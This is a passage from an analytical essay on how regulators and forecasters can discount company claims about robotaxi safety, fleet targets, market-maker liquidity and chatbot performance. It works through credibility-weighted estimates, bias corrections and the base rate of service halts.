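The method's main result also assumes that a strategy trades in proportion to price changes, which a learning program may not do. Aldridge calibrated the method with daily American share prices from 2016 to 2025, whereas the French market makers changed sides within minutes.

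The same calculations also produce an estimate of the spread. This estimate roughly tripled during the pandemic panic of 2020, as it should have, but fell to its lowest level during the interest-rate shock of 2022. Aldridge attributes the fall to prices continuing to move in the same direction, but a regulator who trusted the estimate could have thought that trading had become unusually cheap. For now, the audit is better suited to choosing which firms to investigate than to punishing them.

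### What could carry over to customer service

A regulator could test customer service more cheaply than driving, because the tests need no track and nobody gets hurt. Its staff could pose as customers and bring each bank the same problems, such as a disputed payment or a frozen account, in varied wording. If a bank fails 30 per cent of the time, a test of 200 contacts would usually find a failure rate within about six percentage points of that. The bank couldn't choose which results to publish, and the regulator would count the customers who gave up.

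Hard limits like those used in trading would work for chatbots too. A bank could program its chatbot so that it can't reject a fraud claim or close a dispute without a person's approval, much as a trading system blocks an oversized order. The limit would hold even if the bank's claims about the chatbot's accuracy were wrong. Approvals would take some staff time, so the limit makes sense only for decisions that could do serious harm.

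Regulators could also use Aldridge's idea of judging a system by its results. They could compare how often chatbots and human agents refund similar disputed charges, without knowing how the chatbot works. If the chatbot's refund rate were lower, the regulator could use the comparison to choose which decisions to check by hand, though the difference would not prove the chatbot wrong, since people can be too generous. Banks would have to keep the conversations and record each complaint's final outcome. Customers would still need a right to reach a human for problems that nobody thought to test.

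### When to discount less

Regulators can also hurt people by distrusting safety claims too much. Suppose a company wants to run 2,500 robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year, half of those miles without passengers, and that its passengers would otherwise drive themselves. If the fleet is as safe per mile as Waymo's, it will prevent about 150 injury crashes a year. If it crashes as often per mile as human drivers, the empty miles will cause about 235 additional injury crashes a year.

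A regulator who thinks these two possibilities equally likely should expect full approval to cause about 40 extra injury crashes in the first year. A pilot with 105 cars is better, because it would cause about ten at worst and show within a year which possibility was true. But a regulator who is 90 per cent confident that the fleet is as safe as Waymo's should expect full approval to prevent about 113 injury crashes and the pilot to prevent about five, so insisting on the pilot would mean more than 100 extra injury crashes. With these numbers, full approval should prevent more injury crashes than it causes in the first year if the regulator is more than about 61 per cent confident that the fleet is that safe.

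Regulators may discount safety claims too heavily because the public blames them for a crash by a robotaxi they allowed, but not for crashes by human drivers that earlier approval could have prevented. Political pressure can lead them to discount claims too little. Cathy Chase, who leads a road safety group, told Axios that there seemed to be "a finger on the scale" in favour of mass deployment. On an earnings call, a Tesla executive described NHTSA as a partner in its plans for the Cybercab. Both biases are easier to spot when a regulator publishes its reasons and data.

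Requiring evidence can also protect established companies from competition. If regulators required 100 million driverless miles before allowing any paid service, Waymo would pass and a new American competitor could never start. Regulators should therefore require more evidence as a company's fleet grows. A company might need to pass a driving test and carry full insurance to run 100 cars, then show a good injury record before expanding to 2,500.

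Regulators should discount a company's safety claims less when outsiders have reached similar results with their own methods, as the insurers' researchers did for Waymo's injury crashes. They should also discount them less when a mistake would be visible and easy to reverse. California could take Waymo off its freeways in a day, which makes it safer to give the company the benefit of the doubt on a new route. A bank can test a chatbot on all its customers at once if it only gives out branch opening hours, because a wrong answer wastes a trip. The bank should not have the same freedom with software that decides whether to freeze accounts, since a customer who can't pay the rent may be harmed long before anyone corrects the error.

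## How should forecasters discount industry safety claims?

To predict how many injuries robotaxis will prevent in 2027, a forecaster needs to estimate how safe the cars will be, when service will start in each city and how many cars there will be. Companies often combine these forecasts, but a company can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

Suppose a company plans to run 20,000 robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, and claims they have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Human drivers would have about 3,770 injury crashes over the same billion miles, so if both figures were right, the robotaxis would have about 3,090 fewer. If the true reduction were 70 per cent, they would have about 2,640 fewer. If the reduction were 82 per cent but the company ran only 7,000 cars, they would have about 1,080 fewer. In this example, a forecaster would make a larger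 error by trusting the company's fleet target than by trusting its safety figure.

### The record on launches and fleets

| Company | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | November 2017: a commercial launch in 2019 | First paid driverless rides in June 2022 |
| Cruise | 2022: revenue of $1 billion in 2025 | General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024 |
| Waymo | Early 2018: a commercial driverless service that year | Launched in December 2018 with safety drivers; driverless rides opened to the public in October 2020 |
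| Waymo | March 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years of production, starting around 2020 | About 4,000 cars of all kinds in October 2026 |
| Waymo | May 2025: about 3,500 cars by the end of 2026 | About 4,000 by October 2026 |
| Tesla | April 2019: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020; about 2,000 registered in Texas in December 2026 |
| Tesla | January 2025: unsupervised paid rides in Austin that June | Rides began in June with an employee on board, and without one in January 2026 |
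| Tesla | July 2025: service for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Service in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area only |
| Tesla | January 2026: seven more cities by the end of June | Two by the deadline and three more in July |

Companies missed their launch dates by much less than their fleet targets. Cruise planned to launch in about two years and took four and a half. Tesla planned to offer unsupervised rides in Austin within five months and took 12. Both took a little over twice as long as planned. But Tesla had no robotaxis in the year it had promised a million, and Waymo's fleet in 2026 was still a fifth of the size it had suggested for the early 2020s. A company can launch once its cars work in one place, but to run 20,000 of them it also needs factories, depots, permits and riders in many places, and a delay in any of these can limit the size of the fleet.

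Waymo in 2018 and Tesla in 2025 each met a launch date by keeping an employee in the car. A forecaster therefore has to decide in advance what counts as a launch.

Elon Musk's older predictions for Tesla were less accurate. In June 2016 he said complete autonomy was less than two years away, but Tesla took nine and a half years to carry passengers in one city without an employee on board. Delays seem to be longer when a company still has to invent the technology. By 2026 Tesla had a working service to copy, and most of its launches in new cities were only weeks late.

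Companies also risk less by exaggerating a timetable than by falsifying a crash report. Cruise faced a criminal charge over its crash report. When investors sued Tesla over Musk's timelines, a judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. Forecasters therefore have a reason to trust a company's reported crashes more than its launch dates.

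### Targets for 2026 and 2027

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company plans to grow from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The targets came from unnamed people familiar with the plans, so Waymo would not break a public promise by missing them.

Waymo will probably miss the first target. Its November recall covered 4,488 vehicles. If that was roughly the whole fleet, Waymo would have to add about 3,500 cars in six weeks to meet the target, more than its entire fleet a year earlier. The fleet grew by nearly half in the year before the recall, and at that pace it would reach about 7,000 by the end of 2027.

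Waymo has just borrowed $5 billion, and another 15,500 cars would cost about $2.3 billion even at $150,000 each, so money may not be the obstacle. But Waymo also needs staff and riders. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Unless that rate falls, Waymo will need five times as much remote help to drive five times as many miles.

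Demand is also uncertain. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50 per cent more than a year earlier but only 8 per cent more than in April. Between the second and third quarters, its miles rose by 18 per cent while its rides fell by 3 per cent. Hubbard suggests the fleet may have grown faster than demand, although Waymo could also have been moving cars into new areas. Forecasters estimating how many people will use robotaxis should therefore count rides as well as cars.

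Tesla is also behind its targets for 2026. In January, Musk expected fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the United States by the end of the year. By mid-November, Tesla offered unsupervised rides in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. The company said in October that customers might receive Cybercabs by the end of the year. But *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) points out that customers wouldn't be able to use the cars, so Tesla could meet this date too without delivering what a buyer would expect.

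Still, a forecaster who ignored everything Musk said would have missed Tesla's recent growth. Its registered robotaxi fleet in Texas rose from about 420 cars in early September to 1,958 in early December. That increase is large even if many of the cars aren't carrying passengers yet.

### When company leaders were nearly right

Forecasts of AI progress show the danger of discounting too much. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd found that readers would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six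 to 18 months.

Todd also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked, AI-found solution to one of them in September 2026.

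These results don't show that company leaders are generally reliable. Most of the forecasts depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. It did, so anyone who expected this would have scored well on many questions at once. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and had already argued in early 2025 that very capable AI could arrive by 2030.

The results also concern AI's abilities and revenue, not its safety or how fast robotaxis reach new cities. Unlike a mathematics test, a robotaxi launch requires permits, depots and cars. Faster progress in AI may improve driving software, but it doesn't remove the other delays. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

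A blanket discount on companies' numbers would be too small for some claims and too large for others. If a forecaster halved every number, Musk's million robotaxis for 2020 would become 500,000, when the actual number was zero. Waymo's 2025 target of 3,500 cars would become 1,750, less than half the number it had by October 2026. Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would become 41 per cent, well below the range that the insurers' researchers found.

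### A method in six steps

1. State the claim as a number, with its measure, place and date. Keep safety, launch date and scale separate.
2. Choose a starting estimate that doesn't depend on the company's evidence.
3. Combine that estimate with the company's result, giving the result more weight when it rests on more experience.
4. Estimate the company's bias separately, correct its figure and repeat the third step.
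5. Adjust for new conditions and new software.
6. For a forecast of deployment, add the chance that an incident halts the service.

### Correcting for small samples

Insurers have long had to judge people from short records. A driver who has made no claims for two years may be careful or just lucky, so an insurer sets a price between what the driver's own record suggests and what the average driver would pay. Actuaries, who calculate such prices, give the driver's own record a credibility weight:

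Z = w/(w + K)

Here w is the amount of experience, and K is the amount at which the driver's own record and the group average count equally. If K is eight years, two years of driving give a weight Z of 0.2, and eight years give 0.5. The estimate is Z times the driver's own result plus (1 − Z) times the group average.

In the standard version of the method, K is the variance of one driver's results over time divided by the variance between drivers' true averages. A larger K gives a driver's own record less weight, so a short record counts for little when results vary a lot by chance and for more when drivers really differ from each other.

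*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied this method to Waymo in four cities, using data on 648 crashes over about 116 million driverless miles between June 2025 and April 2026. The data included all crashes in the federal reports, even minor ones, so the resulting weights don't apply directly to injuries.

The weight on each city's own record ranged from 0.12 in Austin to 0.46 in Phoenix. Phoenix had 2.9 crashes per million miles, compared with 5.59 for the four cities together, so its adjusted rate was about 0.46 × 2.9 + 0.54 × 5.59, or 4.4. Jang's weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, so even Phoenix, with nearly 47 million miles, had too few for its own record to get half the weight.

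Austin shows why it helps to move an extreme result towards the average. Its rate was 10.15 crashes per million miles, which this adjustment reduced to 6.12. An error in the mileage probably explains part of the high rate. Jang had to estimate each city's recent miles, and used the city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven since it began. This gave Austin too few miles because it joined late and grew quickly. Using Austin's share of the miles Waymo drove in 2025 would lower the original rate to about 7.6.

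Jang also built a more elaborate model that gives more weight to data from similar cities, based on features such as road layout and population. To test it, Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. The model did far better than one that assumed the same crash rate everywhere, but no better than one that let rates differ between cities without considering which cities were similar. In Jang's simulations, detecting an advantage from accounting for similarity required about 12 cities.

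The elaborate model's predictions for new cities need particular care. It predicts about one crash per million miles in Denver, although none of the four existing cities had fewer than 2.8, probably because its formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. About 99 per cent of the crash records involved one version, which the model estimates multiplied the crash rate by about six (e^1.81). Including that effect would raise the Denver prediction to about six crashes per million miles, close to the average for the existing cities.

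### From 82 per cent to 50

A forecaster can use the same weight to apply a safety claim to a new setting. Suppose Waymo's 82 per cent reduction comes from ordinary city streets, and the forecaster wants to predict its injury rate in a city with snowy winters. The forecaster starts by assuming that Waymo's injury rate equals that of human drivers, then gives the old result a weight of 0.4.

An 82 per cent reduction leaves a crash rate 0.18 times the human rate. The forecaster works with the logarithm of this ratio, because halving a crash rate and doubling it are then equally far from parity:

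ln(0.18) = −1.71
0.4 × −1.71 = −0.69
e^(−0.69) = 0.50

The forecast is about half the human rate. This is a large discount on the industry's claim, but it still implies that the robotaxis will be much safer than human drivers.

The weight of 0.4 is a judgement about how relevant the old evidence is to the new setting. Jang's weights don't apply directly, because they measure how much a city's own record should count, and Waymo has no record in a city it has never entered. A weight of 0.12 would leave a reduction of 19 per cent, and a weight of 0.46 would leave 55 per cent, so a forecaster should publish the weight along with the answer.

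Parity with human drivers is also a sceptical starting point. Jang's paper moves each city's estimate towards the average of other robotaxi cities, not towards the human rate. In Waymo's latest data, injury reductions in the four cities ranged from 65 to 90 per cent, and their average on the log scale was about 80 per cent. A forecaster who started from that average would expect a reduction of about 80 per cent in a fifth city before the cars had driven there.

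For dry streets in a new city, the average of other Waymo cities is the better starting point, because it comes from the same company doing much the same job. That average is less suitable for a Denver snowstorm. In Jang's model, Austin and Phoenix are the existing Waymo cities most like Denver, but the model's weather measures cover only rain and fog. On ice, even assuming parity with human drivers might be too generous, because a robotaxi could do worse.

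### Bias does not shrink with more data

A large sample reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct a biased measure. If a company misses a fifth of its injury crashes, its reported crash rate will be a fifth too low whether its cars have driven one million miles or one billion, though the larger sample will make the rate look more precise.

To estimate the bias, a forecaster can compare company figures with independent ones for the same outcome. Driving has one good pair of figures, with Waymo reporting 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and IIHS finding 81 per cent fewer. The remaining crash rates are 0.18 and 0.19 of the baseline, so the forecaster would multiply Waymo's rate by only about 1.06. A more pessimistic reading of the IIHS data gives a 72 per cent reduction, which would raise the multiplier to about 1.56.

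A single pair can't show much about a company's usual bias, and this one agreed partly by luck. A forecaster might reasonably choose a correction of 1.3, near the middle of that range, which would raise the relative crash rate from 0.18 to 0.23 and lower the reduction from 82 to 77 per cent. Repeating the calculation for the snowy city would then give a reduction of 44 per cent instead of 50. In this example, the change of setting affects the estimate much more than the correction for company bias does.

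Companies can also choose which figure to headline. Waymo's data to December 2025 show 96 per cent fewer crashes that set off its own cars' airbags, 92 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes of any kind. All three figures can be correct. A forecaster should choose the measure that fits the question before looking at the results, then find an independent figure for the same measure.

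### New roads and new software

A forecaster can sometimes adjust for new conditions more precisely than by picking a weight. For example, Waymo breaks down its injury crashes by type. At the human rate, its cars would have had 262 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had ten. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 57 against an expected 102.

Freeways have no ordinary intersections and few pedestrians or cyclists, so a freeway forecast should leave out those three types of crash. Removing them leaves 99 injury crashes against an expected 292, a reduction of 66 per cent. So even if Waymo's cars avoided every other type of crash as well on freeways as on city streets, the forecast should fall from 82 per cent to about 66. That doesn't allow for higher speeds or the cars' trouble with construction zones. A forecaster who has made this correction should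 use a weight larger than 0.4, to avoid discounting twice for the same change.

New software makes old evidence less relevant, even on familiar roads. Jang treats each release as a possible sudden change in risk, but the public data list only three versions, and nearly all the crashes involved one of them. Outsiders therefore can't measure each update's effect.

Forecasters can still count older miles for less. Waymo drove about 100 million of its 271 million miles in the first half of 2026, so counting the earlier miles at half reduces the total to the equivalent of about 186 million. With Jang's K of 56 million as a rough guide, the weight on Waymo's own record falls from 0.83 to 0.77. If forecasters again start from parity, the estimated reduction on Waymo's usual streets falls only from 76 to 73 per cent.

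A forecaster who gave old miles less weight would still not have predicted the August 2025 update that made some cars drive past stopped school buses. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that an update doubles the injury rate for three months. This raises the expected rate for the year by only 2.5 per cent (0.1 × 0.25), so it hardly changes a forecast of average safety. The same risk could change a forecast of deployment much more, because a regulator might stop the service.

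### The chance of a halt

Past suspensions give a rough base rate, the frequency of an event in similar earlier cases. Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Tesla have offered driverless rides to the American public for a combined ten years or so. In that time, one company, Cruise, had to halt its whole service and never recovered. This suggests that each company has about a 10 per cent chance per year of such a shutdown.

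With only one event, the true figure could be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 43 per cent a year. Uber's nine-month halt in 2018 is further evidence that a single crash can stop a programme. But Uber's cars had human operators, so counting that halt would require counting all the years in which companies tested with operators and had no halt.

Partial halts are much more common. Waymo's public freeway service had two long suspensions in about ten months of operation. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next six months of operation would be about 70 per cent (1 − e^(−1.2)). Better software could lower that chance, but Waymo had already tried to repair its software before resuming service after the first suspension, and the second still followed.

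A partial halt may do little damage to the whole business. In July and August 2026, after Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways, it gave about 288,000 rides a week in California, according to Hubbard. That was 13 per cent below April's peak, and some of the fall may have been seasonal. In September, after freeway service began to return, rides reached a new record. Forecasters should allow for frequent interruptions when predicting airport trips by freeway, but make a much smaller correction when predicting all Waymo rides.

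A forecaster can apply these steps to Waymo's target of 20,000 cars. Past growth suggests about 7,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo has new money and beat its 2025 target, but it missed its 2018 target by a wide margin, so the forecaster might give the new target a weight of 0.3. On the log scale, this produces a forecast of about 9,600 cars. There is also roughly a 10 per cent chance that a halt leaves almost none of them in service. Multiplying 9,600 by the 90 per cent chance of no halt gives an average of about 8,600, but reporting the forecast and the chance of a halt separately is more useful, because a halt would leave far fewer cars than the average.

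The chance of a halt may also grow with the fleet. If serious incidents are equally likely on every mile, a fleet that drives five times as far will have five times as many. Safer software could offset this, and regulators may react less strongly to one incident in a large fleet with a good record. One past shutdown can't show which effect is stronger.

### A trading claim

FIA EPTA's claim that its members are always ready to buy and sell contains no number, so a forecaster first needs to turn it into a testable question. The forecaster could ask whether market makers will keep buying, on balance, throughout the next day when many companies' shares fall sharply together. If the strongest form of the claim is true, the answer should almost always be yes.

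The French study of market makers found 27 such falls on only two days. Falls on the same day have much the same cause, so the amount of experience, w, is closer to two than to 27. On both days, market makers joined the selling. If the forecaster starts with a 50 per cent chance that they will keep buying and sets both w and K at two days, Z is 0.5 and the chance falls to 25 per cent (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50).

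The researchers had no obvious commercial interest in the result, so the forecaster has less reason to correct it for bias. But the evidence comes from Paris in 2013, and trading software and exchange rules have changed since, which is a reason to move the estimate somewhat back towards 50 per cent. The later finding that fast traders stopped supplying liquidity when several shares moved at once is a reason to keep it low. Data from many more calm days would not improve the estimate.

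### A customer-service claim

Klarna said in 2024 that customers resolved their inquiries in under two minutes with its AI assistant, compared with 11 minutes before. This is also a reduction of about 82 per cent, but forecasters should discount it differently from Waymo's. The assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, so luck played almost no part and Z is close to 1.

Bias is a much bigger problem, because the assistant may have handled easier questions than the human agents did. Nobody has published an independent figure to compare with Klarna's. Until someone does, a forecaster estimating how much faster the same customer would get the same answer could take the midpoint on the log scale between no improvement and the full claim, which is a reduction of about 57 per cent, to just under five minutes. This estimate is little more than a guess, and it doesn't measure whether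 the answer solved the problem.

Klarna's forecasts about savings and scale deserve a smaller discount. Klarna says its assistant has saved it a lot of money and does more work than it did at launch. This suggests that the company was more accurate in predicting how much work it could automate than how customers would like the result. By contrast, Waymo's safety figure held up well against an outside check, but its 2018 fleet target was far too high.
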